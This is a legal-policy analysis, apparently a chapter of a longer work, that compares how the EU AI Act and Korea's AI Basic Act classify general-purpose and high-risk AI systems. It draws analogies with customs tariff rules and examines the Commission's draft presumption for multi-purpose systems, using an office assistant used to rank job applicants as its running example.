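The Act's wording does not settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. ESM3 performs several distinct tasks within biology, such as generating new protein sequences, predicting structures and identifying functions, and it exceeds the recitals' figure of a billion parameters. The annex on systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and another recital refers to lower barriers to weapons development. However, the recitals' examples of general-purpose models handle text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines give stronger grounds for excluding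 ESM3, because it does not generate human language and the guidelines list models of physical systems among those that are too narrow.

Compute may be a bigger obstacle than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which would put it well above the 10^23 criterion and leave language as the only obstacle. That figure looks too high for a model of this size. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (units of training data). With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the team reports, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For the 98-billion-parameter version, it gives about 4.5 × 10^23, much closer to the published figure, which probably belongs to that version. If so, the version that anyone can download fails both parts of the Commission's criterion.

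The team wants the Commission to interpret generality more broadly, designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model, and revise its guidelines, none of which would require new legislation. But if the Commission only dropped the language condition, the downloadable version of ESM3 would probably still fall short of the compute figure. The team's alternative, a test for generality within a specialised field, would help more, provided it did not keep the same figure.

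A more thorough remedy would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would close the gap, but it would also abandon the idea that generality matters most, because the class would be based on dangerous capability alone. Dangerous capability seems the better basis for biological weapons, since a narrow model can also be useful to an attacker.

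The team also proposes adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Those controls cover some biotechnology but not the models. The change would address transfers abroad, though not misuse inside the EU.

### Is this still regulation by risk?

The ESM3 case suggests that the EU class is too narrow, while Ebers (2024) objects to its basis. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers, a law professor whose paper had support from the technology trade association CCIA Europe, argues that a risk-based law should regulate applications rather than the technology. The duties it imposes should match the risk of a particular system used for a particular purpose. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so Ebers sees no way to set precise standards for its risks.

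Ebers adds that systemic risk differs in kind from the Act's ordinary concept of risk, which combines probability and severity. Systemic risk concerns effects on the EU market or on society as a whole, and Ebers criticizes the Act for giving developers no guidance on what to look for.

The 2025 code of practice answers part of this complaint. It treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as central to systemic risk, so developers now know of some specific dangers to test for. Ebers had expected a code to help developers show compliance but not to make systemic risks measurable, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that a model will contribute to an attack. The same difficulty affects other parts of the Act. Ebers also argues that violations of fundamental rights are hard to measure by degree, and the Act's rules for individual uses exist partly to protect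 those rights. Rejecting the model class for lack of numbers would therefore mean rejecting much of the rest of the Act too.

Regulating applications also has a practical limit, because it requires someone who offers or runs them. When a person downloads a model and misuses it at home, there may be no seller or employer for a regulator to deal with. The developer may have been the last party able to test the model or limit access to it.

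Ebers's criticisms of the 10^25 threshold are harder to dismiss. Risk also depends on a model's architecture, the quality of its training data and the context in which people use it. Models below the threshold can be as risky as models above it, and can outperform larger ones. Ebers also reports that the number was largely a political choice, made after France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

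The Act's drafters allowed for some of this. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold. The lobbying doesn't prove that the threshold selects the wrong models, but it is a good reason not to treat 10^25 as a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models. Compute also has an advantage over benchmarks, because a developer can estimate it before training is complete.

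The tariff's definition of a computer is better in one respect, because a customs official can check whether users can program a machine by examining it. To find out a model's training compute, a regulator usually has to rely on the developer's records, and the figure describes how the developer made the model rather than what it can do. Regulators can reasonably use compute to decide which models to examine first, but low training compute is weak evidence that a model is safe.

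### The office assistant and its model

Suppose the developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train the office assistant's model. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Unless the developer rebuts this presumption, it must test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and it must reduce that risk, even though no customer bought the assistant for that purpose. In Korea, the model would fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold and stay outside the class.

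The company that sells the assistant provides only a system, so the model duties remain with the developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The seller's chat window and standing instructions involve no training.

If the seller restricted the assistant to writing letters, a customs official who followed *Ikegami* might treat it as a letter-writing machine. Customs law has one object to classify at the border, whereas the AI Act can classify the model and the system separately. Under the Act, the assistant might stop being a general-purpose system, but the model inside it would keep its class and the developer would keep its duties.

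Now suppose the seller switches to a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Customers may see no difference in their letters, but the presumption no longer applies. The model's developer has only the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content, unless evaluations show high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates the model.

The switch changes very little for the job applicants. Whether they get a fair ranking depends on the criteria the employer types in, how well the model applies them, and whether a recruiter checks the result. The developer can test for bias in general and warn its customers, but it doesn't know which of them use the model to rank people. The model's class also doesn't settle whether the seller and the employer should have the duties that come with a recruitment tool.

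## Classifying each use where it occurs

One way to resolve the difficulty is to classify each customer's use of the office assistant instead of the assistant itself. A company that drafts letters with it would have a low-risk deployment, while a company that ranks job applicants with it would have a high-risk one, even though both rent the same software running on the same model.

The duties then apply to the uses that could cause harm. Nobody has to carry out a conformity assessment to write letters with the assistant, and job applicants are protected even if only one customer in a thousand uses it for recruitment, whereas a rule based on the assistant's principal function would not take that use into account.

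Several governments, including those of Britain, India and Singapore, prefer to regulate AI by its applications, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Singapore's national strategy contrasts AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose whom to hire. Park argues that the harms AI can cause vary widely and are hard to separate from those that each field's own laws already cover, so applying one set of AI rules to every field tends to produce too much regulation, some of it duplicated.

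The drawback is that somebody has to find out what customers do with a product after they buy it. Customs authorities have the same problem with a few kinds of goods.

### Duty rates that depend on the buyer

Under an actual-use rule, the duty depends on what the buyer does with the goods, unlike in Grainger's coffee example, where it was the same however the beans were used. The United States has a general procedure for such goods, which applies unless a more specific rule governs them, according to eCFR's *Circumstances in which applicable*. CustomsMobile's *Conditions required to be met* lists the usual conditions for the lower rate: the importer must intend the favoured use when the goods arrive, someone must actually use them that way, and customs must receive proof within three years.

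The importer declares the intended use when the goods arrive. According to FindLaw's *Declaration of intent*, choosing an actual-use line on the entry form can count as the declaration, but an official who isn't satisfied that the goods will go to that use must require a written one. The importer then pays the lower rate, or nothing, and customs does not yet finalize the bill.

The timing of the declaration can decide a case. TariffLens' *HQ 961431 Revoked; Declaration of Intended Use Under Actual Use Provision* concerns an importer of farm machinery engines that filed its declaration 21 days after the entry summary. US customs first ruled that the importer could still claim the special rate, but later revoked that ruling.

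Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the proof is a certificate signed by the factory manager, the end user or someone else who knows what happened to the goods. It must describe the processing in enough detail to show that the use took place. One certificate can cover all the goods a buyer bought from one importer over a period, if the importer lists them. If customs receives no proof within three years, it charges the ordinary rate.

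Blackstrap molasses, the thick syrup left over from sugar refining, gets the lower rate without a certificate. The importer still declares the intended use and deposits the estimated duty, but a limit on sugar content replaces proof of use, presumably because molasses with so little sugar has few other uses. Software built only to sort CVs also has few other uses, unlike the office assistant.

Under the EU's end-use procedure, in Article 254 of the Union Customs Code, an importer needs authorisation in advance and normally has to give a guarantee. Customs then supervises the goods until someone puts them to the favoured use, exports them or destroys them. If the holder uses them for something else, the ordinary duty falls due. For goods that can be used repeatedly, customs may continue to supervise for up to two years after the first use. The holder can also transfer its obligations to another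 business that meets the conditions, so the obligations can follow the goods down a supply chain.

Both procedures show that a legal system can treat two identical objects differently because of what their owners do with them. The analogy with AI is limited because a tonne of steel ends up in one product, while an employee can use the same subscription for letters in the morning and CVs in the afternoon. A certificate about last month's use is therefore little evidence of today's. The European rule for goods in repeated use is a closer model, but it too ends, while a subscription can run for years.

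Customs can leave it to importers to come forward with evidence, because they want the special treatment and pay the ordinary rate if they stay silent. For AI, the special treatment is a burden that customers avoid by staying silent, so a regulator that relied on them to come forward would mostly hear from the most conscientious companies. Mistakes can also be harder to fix with AI, since a rejected job applicant can't easily get the job later, while an importer can pay missing duty with little lasting damage.

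### The EU's list of uses

The European Commission describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The one that matters for the office assistant is being used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act.

Annex III covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit and welfare benefits
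- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

The annex lists particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk just because it works in one of them. Under employment, the listed uses include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring how people perform at work. A system for ordering paper falls under none of the listed uses, whether it belongs to a hospital or a recruitment agency.

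Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The exception covers systems for four kinds of work. A system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a common format. It may improve a person's finished work, for instance by polishing the wording of a manager's written assessment. It may look for patterns in earlier decisions, such as a recruiter's marks suddenly becoming harsher, as long as it doesn't replace or influence the original judgment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating applications.

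Even so, a system in a listed field is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A tool that scores applicants on their likely performance will usually be profiling them, even if it plays only a small part in the final choice.

These exceptions give a provider a reason to divide a high-risk job among several harmless-looking tools. Suppose one tool extracts qualifications from CVs, another matches them against the vacancy, and a third sorts the results. Each might pass as procedural or preparatory on its own, but together they rank the applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would address this by assessing linked tools or agents together when they serve one decision. That seems right, because an applicant's chances depend on the ranking, not on how many programs produced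 it.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Annex III lists uses, but the Act still classifies systems, based on the purpose the provider intended. It therefore needs a rule for customers who use a system for something else. Article 25(1)(c), which expressly mentions general-purpose AI systems, can make such a customer the provider of a high-risk system.

This resembles the customs rules on change of use, because a user's later actions can alter the legal treatment of an unchanged product. But the consequences here are much heavier. An importer who abandons the favoured use has to pay the ordinary duty, while an employer who turns an office assistant into a recruitment tool takes on the work of a manufacturer for software that another company wrote.

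No employer has to do any of this yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for the listed uses shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

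Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 25 is in Section 3, so the rule that makes a customer into a provider is also postponed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished groundwork, including technical standards, conformity assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines. Until the new date, an employer who ranks applicants with AI must follow data protection and discrimination law, but not the Act's high-risk rules.

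### Korea's high-impact class

South Korea's AI Basic Act lists no prohibited practices, and it places less weight than the EU's on what the provider intended. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft official guideline, describes a two-step test. The system must operate in a listed field, and it must be likely to significantly affect, or pose a risk to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

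Six of the ten fields mainly concern physical safety: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. The other four are the use of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests, decisions by public bodies, the assessment of schoolchildren, and judgments that significantly affect someone's rights or duties, such as hiring and loan reviews.

The second step in the draft guideline was to assess the rights at stake and how much the system increases the risk to them. Assessors could use numerical indicators but could not rely on them entirely. They also had to consider the system's purpose, functions, context of use and benefits, and how acceptable society finds it. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a guide for businesses checked against the law in August 2026, recommends recording who the system affects, how often harm might occur and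 whether anyone could reverse it.

The ministry published the final guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*. Park reports that the January guideline narrowed the class considerably. In recruitment, the class covers only fully automated hiring. The ministry said that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and that the rules target future risks.

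A tool that gives recruiters a "top 5" is therefore high-risk in the EU's draft examples, but if a person makes the final choice, it probably falls outside the Korean class. The EU's position is more convincing, because a recruiter who interviews only the top five of 200 candidates has let the software reject the other 195.

Korea offers companies more help with borderline cases than the EU does. Before a company provides a product, it must check whether the AI in it is high-impact, and if it is unsure it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm. The minister must then decide, and may set up a specialised committee for advice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* also describes this formal procedure and the optional committee. Under the EU Act, a provider that thinks its system falls outside the listed uses makes that assessment itself.

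The Korean procedure somewhat resembles a binding tariff ruling, which also settles a classification in advance. But an importer's goods stay the same after the ruling, while a confirmation that an assistant is not high-impact is reliable only if the company has accurately described how people will use it.

### Who has the duties in Korea

Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. They must also try to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, though they face no penalty if they don't.

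The Act divides AI businesses into those that develop AI and those that use a developer's AI to provide a product or service. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter by the law firm Shin & Kim on the Act and the content industry, names Naver and OpenAI as developers. It gives Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as a possible example of a business using AI. Someone who only makes content with an AI tool is a user and has no duties as an AI business.

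The ministry's guideline on operators' duties gives most tasks, including risk management, testing, monitoring and human oversight, to both developers and the businesses that use their AI. Only developers have to prepare the grounds for explaining results and an overview of the training data. The businesses have to draw up and carry out the policy for explaining results.

An employer that buys hiring software might seem to be a business using AI, but the ministry interprets the term as covering companies that provide AI products or services to others. Park illustrates the result with a developer, a reseller, an employer and a job applicant:

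| Role | EU AI Act | Korean ministry's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of hiring software | Provider, with high-risk duties | Developer and business using AI, with high-impact duties |
| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | Business using AI, with high-impact duties |
| Employer | Deployer, with high-risk duties | User, whom the others must protect |
| Job applicant | Affected person, whom the Act protects | Affected person, outside most of the protections |

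Park objects that this protects the hiring company instead of the job seeker. The guideline on operators' duties recommends considering affected people too, but Park sees no basis for this in the Act. Park has a stake in the debate, as a member of the presidential council that wants the Act amended. The objection is still sound, because a law that classifies AI by its use should give some duties to whoever controls that use.

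Before the rules were final, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked the ministry to separate more clearly the duties of developers, who build systems, from those of deployers, who integrate them into services.

According to Park, the ministry's guidelines do not make clear whether general-purpose models fall outside the high-impact rules, which would free their developers of duties for later uses they can't control. Unlike the EU's Article 25, neither the Act nor the guidelines transfer duties from one company to another when someone changes a system's purpose.

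### Can an employer assess a model it did not build?

An employer using a model to rank job applicants knows the vacancy, the criteria and who applied, but usually knows little about the model's training data or the errors its developer found in testing. Critics of classification by use can fairly ask how such an employer can judge whether the model is fit for the task.

An employer can test a model without access to its internal workings. The employer can submit the same CV under two names and check whether the ranking changes. It can also use the model to rank the applicants for an old vacancy and compare the results with the recruiters' choices.

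Small employers, however, will struggle to learn much from real applications. Suppose the assistant shortlists 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women with similar qualifications. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an employer would need about 390 applicants of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A company that hires three people a year will never reach that number. Testing with pairs of altered CVs requires fewer cases, but someone has to design the test and repeat it whenever the seller changes the model.

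Classifying each use where it occurs also requires making companies further up the chain share what they know. Under the EU Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the human oversight it needs. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Cobalt describes the documentation passed between model providers, system providers and deployers as a continuing obligation that needs resources throughout.

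These duties work best when everyone knows the use from the start. A cautious seller of an ordinary assistant will forbid high-risk uses in its terms. An employer that uses the assistant for one anyway then has a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the seller's help. This may push employers towards software made for recruitment, which would be good if they notice the problem before they start.

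Information sharing is also limited in the other direction. The Korean guidelines require developers to monitor systems after deployment, collect feedback, and give information and training to the businesses that use them. Park points out that developers often have no contact with the people affected and no practical way to intervene. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download may not know who is using it.

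Park's own division of responsibility is more workable. Where AI affects people's rights, as in hiring, the deployer should ensure that a person takes part in each decision, because the deployer makes the final one. Where AI affects physical safety, as in a power grid, the developer should oversee the system and be able to intervene in an emergency. The developer of the assistant's model would still test it for general faults, but the employer would be responsible for each shortlist.

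### Agents that choose their own tasks

Classifying AI by use depends on somebody knowing the use before it begins. The use is harder to know in advance with an AI agent, because a person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps.

Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent might advertise the job, collect applications, compare the candidates and invite five of them to an interview, although nobody asked it to rank them. A regulator can classify the goal, because filling a vacancy is recruitment whichever steps the agent takes. The draft rule on linked systems would prevent the employer from treating each step as a separate minor tool.

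A use is harder to classify when the agent's goal is vaguer. If a manager asks an agent to clear a crowded inbox that includes job applications, the agent may answer the most promising applicants first and leave the others until the vacancy has closed. The manager never chose a high-risk use, and neither the seller nor the employer could have named it in a declaration. The rule on linked systems doesn't help much, because the agent may choose and combine its tools only after it starts work.

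One reply is to classify an agent by what its deployer allows it to do. An employer can keep the agent out of the recruitment mailbox or require a person's approval before it replies to an applicant. An inspector can check those permissions before the agent is used. An agent that can read and answer job applications would then count as a recruitment system until its deployer restricted it.

The restrictions make the agent less useful, and they work only if the software can recognise the situations they cover, which is difficult when an email to an applicant looks much like any other email. Still, permissions are a better basis than tasks for a class that has to be settled in advance, because only the permissions exist before the agent starts. The deployer of an agent with very broad permissions would have to accept the strictest class that any of them could lead to. That would amount to classifying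 the system by its possible uses, which the per-use approach was supposed to avoid.

### When an employee improvises

Suppose the employer bought the assistant to write letters, and a recruiter pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five. The employer didn't plan this and may have forbidden it. The seller can't see it without reading its customers' work, which many would refuse to allow.

The recruiter is working for the employer, so the exclusion for personal, non-professional use does not apply. It is less clear whether one request changes the assistant's intended purpose under Article 25(1)(c). The harm to applicants is the same as if the employer had planned the use, which is a reason to treat the request as a change of purpose. But a conformity assessment has to come before the use, and nobody can carry one out for a two-minute task.

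A sensible interpretation would distinguish an isolated request from a regular practice. An employer that discovers an isolated request should stop it and have a person reconsider the applications. If managers know that recruiters regularly rank candidates this way and let them continue, ranking has become one of the purposes for which the company uses the assistant, and the company should have the duties of a provider. The employer is also best able to prevent the problem, by training its staff and restricting what recruiters can upload. US customs similarly relies on factory managers to certify how their factories used imported goods, because the managers are in a position to know.

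In Korea, under the ministry's interpretation, the employer would be a user and have none of the duties of an AI business. The seller offered a tool for letters, so it had no particular reason to treat its product as high-impact. The improvised ranking could therefore leave no one with a duty to the applicants under the Act's high-impact rules.

### Two customers of the office assistant

Suppose a translation agency and a supermarket chain both subscribe to the office assistant. The agency uses it to polish letters to clients, while the chain uses it to rank applicants for jobs in its shops.

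In the EU, the agency has no high-risk duties. The chain's use is listed in Annex III, and the exceptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to apply, because ranking applicants influences whom the chain hires and probably involves profiling them. If the seller's terms exclude recruitment, the chain has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, it would have to complete the conformity assessment before it started ranking people, and Article 25 would not entitle it to the seller's help. If the terms don't exclude recruitment, the seller may be the provider, and under the Commission's draft guidelines it would be presumed to be the provider if it sold the system without restrictions.

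The chain's other uses keep their existing classification. Its marketing department can go on writing leaflets with the assistant without keeping the logs required for high-risk uses, provided the chain can keep this work separate from the ranking of applicants. Separate accounts would help, with the ranking function available only to trained recruiters. The chain could also give the seller a yearly statement of its uses, modelled on the American certificate that covers many purchases at once, though the seller would have little way to check it.

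In Korea, the classification depends mainly on whether recruiters make the decision after the ranking. If they read the applications and choose for themselves, the chain's use probably falls outside the high-impact class. If the assistant rejects applicants automatically, the use is probably high-impact, but the duties belong to the companies that supply the assistant, and they may not know that the chain has removed recruiters from the decision.

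## Presuming high risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses

The seller of the office assistant may never learn that a supermarket chain uses it to rank job applicants. But the seller chose to offer the product for any office task, and ranking applicants is one. Arguably, a provider that leaves its system's purpose open should have the duties of the stricter class, and a provider that wants the lighter class should state which uses it rules out.

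The provider can settle whether the assistant is meant for high-risk uses more easily than anyone else, because it writes the manual, the contract and the advertisements. For much the same reason, courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. The presumption also requires the provider to make the assistant fit for recruitment, so that each employer doesn't have to repeat the work. Small employers would gain most, since they rarely have enough applicants to test a ranking for bias.

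The European Commission took up a version of this argument in paragraphs 10 to 14 of its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026.

### What the draft asks of a provider

Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose, which depends on what the provider has written about the system. The Commission contrasts this with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect. Under paragraph 11, a provider should describe the system's functions and intended use unambiguously. If the system is meant for many contexts, the provider should describe those too, so that it is possible to tell whether any of them would make the system high-risk.

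Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. The relevant documents are the instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. The Act's definition does not name contracts, terms of service or usage policies, so the Commission has widened the evidence, which can help or hurt a provider.

The presumption applies when the provider's materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and do not limit its application or exclude high-risk uses consistently. The Commission then treats the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The presumption does not apply to a broad product whose provider consistently excludes those uses.

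The Commission adds that this applies "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. It also says that a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning in effect promote them. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently across all its materials.

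Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the assessment itself, and national market surveillance authorities supervise it. A provider in doubt can ask those authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk. Paragraph 14 is a reminder that a customer who changes a system's purpose can take on a provider's obligations. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that rule.

### Still a draft

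The Commission published the draft guidelines after its deadline of 2 February 2026. The consultation was originally due to close on 23 June, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but the Commission later extended it to 23 July. In September, the European Partnership for Democracy expected the final version by the end of the year (*Intentionality Unlocked*, 2026).

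No final version had appeared by early December, so paragraph 12 remains as the European Commission first published it. The Court of Justice could disregard even a final version if it contradicted the Act, as it did with the Commission's explanatory notes in the Sky+ case.

### What industry and civil society told the Commission

Business groups mostly disliked the passage. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that they feared the draft would classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk.

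The fullest objection comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Before the draft existed, BSA had urged the Commission not to treat all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk. Its response of 15 July, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose AI systems. (Under paragraph 90, a minor tool that forms part of a larger high-risk system cannot use the Act's exceptions.) BSA wants contract terms and usage policies to count when a provider actively limits high-risk uses, and asks for examples of sufficient limits. It also argues that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use has changed the system's purpose and should be responsible for the result, because the seller may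 be unable to see or control what customers do.

BSA's September position paper, *Draft Guidelines … Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), is blunter. It says paragraphs 11 and 12 turn a test of intended purpose into a "capability test", and objects that the Commission is making a fundamental change through guidance. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of industry and commerce, asked more mildly for clearer responsibilities along the value chain and more examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk class.

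Civil society groups worried more about systems that might escape high-risk classification. EPD focused on elections, where the Act's high-risk list covers AI systems intended to influence how people vote. EPD had earlier criticised this part of the Act because having to show intention made it hard to classify almost any system as high-risk. Under the draft, a general-purpose chatbot does not fall into the election category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as clearly refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about how and where to vote. EPD infers that the Commission could treat a chatbot without such safeguards like a voter advice application, a tool that matches people with parties. EPD welcomes this but thinks the rule is hard to find in the text, and wants the Commission to state it explicitly and explain which safeguards are sufficient.

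The digital rights group CDT Europe pointed out that the way a customer deploys a general-purpose model can make it high-risk, whatever its first provider had in mind. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the group asked the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose takes on a provider's responsibilities.

BSA and EPD want opposite things from the presumption, but both ask the Commission to show what an adequate limit looks like. Paragraph 12 gives no example. This omission is the easiest fault to correct in the final version, and perhaps the one that matters most to a seller deciding what limit to write.

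### Who decides what a multi-purpose tool is for?

DLA Piper instead argues that the user defines the intended purpose of tools such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, because the user determines the specific use. The user may therefore take on a provider's obligations if that use is high-risk. The firm accepts that paragraph 12 complicates this argument, because it in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that presumption may be hard to rebut.

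This reading fits the case of the office assistant, since the supermarket chain, not the seller, decided to rank people. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended "by the provider". In its chapter on the listed uses, the European Commission likewise equates intended use with the purpose the provider defines. The provider must also assess that use before putting the system on the market, even if nobody is using it yet. If users defined the purpose, a general-purpose system would have no purpose to assess at that point.

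A customer that replaces the seller's purpose with its own becomes a provider itself, but this rule assumes there was an earlier purpose to change. A customer that ranks job applicants with a letter-writing tool has changed the tool's purpose, but this is much less clear if the tool was sold for "any office task".

BSA has a better argument, based on the wording of the rule on changed purposes. The rule expressly covers general-purpose systems that are not yet high-risk, so the legislators must have expected some to exist. They also excused a seller from helping the new provider if the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk changes. This suggests they expected some sellers not to rule out such changes and still have systems that were not high-risk. Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system from a seller who had not ruled them out would normally be high-risk from the start.

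The argument makes the presumption look more like a new rule than an explanation of the old one, and a court might reasonably ask why the legislators did not write it themselves. But it doesn't defeat the presumption entirely. General-purpose systems whose providers consistently exclude high-risk uses would still fall outside the high-risk class, so the category BSA wants to save would survive, though it would be smaller. Narrow products would fall outside the class even without an exclusion, because their sellers never present them as suitable for everything.

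### Does foreseeable misuse become intended purpose?

Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system must consider both its intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse when managing risks, but only the intended purpose determines whether the system is high-risk. The Act makes this distinction because, if every foreseeable use counted as intended, a misuse that the provider had only predicted could change the system's class.

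When a seller offers a product for any office task, the Commission's presumption simply takes that description literally. Ranking job applicants is an office task, so the presumption is not treating a misuse of the product as an intended use.

The case is harder when a seller describes the assistant as "writing help for every department" and never mentions recruitment. That description includes human resources, where some staff will foreseeably paste in CVs. An authority would have to decide whether this use is the seller's purpose or the customer's misuse. If it asks only whether the use was foreseeable, it does what BSA complains about.

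The phrase "in particular" makes this worse because it can be read in two ways. It may introduce an example, so that foreseeable high-risk uses are the clearest cases of a presumption that also covers the rest of the list. Or the Commission may have meant it as a limit, so that an open-ended description covers only those high-risk uses that the product could realistically serve. A text-only assistant can't recognise faces in a crowd, so it would be odd to class it as a biometric system because its seller didn't exclude that use.

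The limiting interpretation is more sensible, and it makes BSA's proposed remedy risky. BSA wants the Commission to remove the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses, but removing only that sentence would leave the presumption in place without the words that might confine it to realistic uses. BSA would do better to ask the Commission to replace "in particular" with "only".

Other parts of the draft are more favourable to sellers. In the passage on elections, the European Commission requires a system to be directed towards influencing voters, not just "incidentally capable" of doing so. Under a footnote on recruitment, systems for comparing tenders are not high-risk just because they could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, as long as they do not in practice select or exclude the person instead of the offer. This resembles *TDK-Lambda*, where compatibility with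 a use did not make it the converters' main use.

Paragraph 12 is consistent with these passages only if the presumption rests on what the seller has claimed. A seller that advertises a product for everything has made a claim that covers recruitment, but a seller of tender software has not made such a claim just because the software could be used on people. The Commission should state in the final version that the presumption rests on the seller's claim, and use foreseeability only to narrow that claim.

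### A fallback that leans towards caution

Customs law also has a fallback for cases that stay doubtful, the last-heading rule in Rule 3(c). Like the Commission's fallback, it lets an official classify something without deciding which attribute matters most. The tariff's rule depends only on the order of the headings, while the Commission's always leads to the stricter class. If the Commission's fallback wrongly treats a system as high-risk, a company has done unnecessary paperwork, but the opposite error could leave job applicants without protection.

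An official turns to Rule 3(c) only after trying to find the essential character, but an authority can apply the presumption without trying to weigh the assistant's uses against each other. This saves effort, but it also means that a product can be high-risk because of a use that hardly any customer has tried, which a principal-function rule is meant to prevent.

The main reason to regard the presumption as fair is that a provider can avoid it by writing better documents, whereas an importer can't change how the tariff is numbered. The presumption works partly by drawing out information, since the provider, who knows most about the product, must either exclude high-risk uses or have the product presumed high-risk. It also gives providers a motive to write whatever keeps them out of the high-risk class, as importers sometimes do with their declarations.

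### The cost of caution

If few providers exclude high-risk uses, nearly every general-purpose assistant could be classified as high-risk. DLA Piper observes that many providers advertise uses in human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to areas on the Act's high-risk list. The classification seems right for those providers, since a company that advertises its assistant to recruiters should do what the Act requires of recruitment software. It is more doubtful for providers that describe a broad product and advertise none of these uses.

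The burden on providers could be large, because an open-ended purpose covers many high-risk uses. A provider would have to give accuracy figures, but an assistant that ranks warehouse staff well may mark school essays badly or misjudge borrowers. The provider would therefore need a separate evaluation for each realistic use, including uses that no customer has asked for. Companies that follow harmonised technical standards are legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The European Parliament reported that the others were still in development.

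The presumption would also burden customers. If the whole assistant is high-risk, then on a literal reading even a translation agency that uses it only to polish letters has the duties of a high-risk deployer, though this makes nobody safer.

Most sellers would presumably prefer to exclude the high-risk uses, but exclusion also has a drawback. The line between high-risk and exempt uses is often too fine for a short list of forbidden uses to capture. The European Commission gives the example of a system that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and the required skills, the system performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. It is high-risk if it works out the required skills from a rough description of the post. An office manager who asks the assistant to "write an advert for a warehouse supervisor" is asking for the high-risk kind of help, probably without knowing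 it.

A cautious provider might therefore ban all recruitment uses. Customers would lose uses that the Commission considers exempt, such as acknowledging applications or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. They would also lose some high-risk uses that could be beneficial with proper safeguards. For example, a small charity with 300 applicants and one part-time recruiter may treat applicants more consistently with a tested ranking tool than without one, and it may not be able to afford specialised software.

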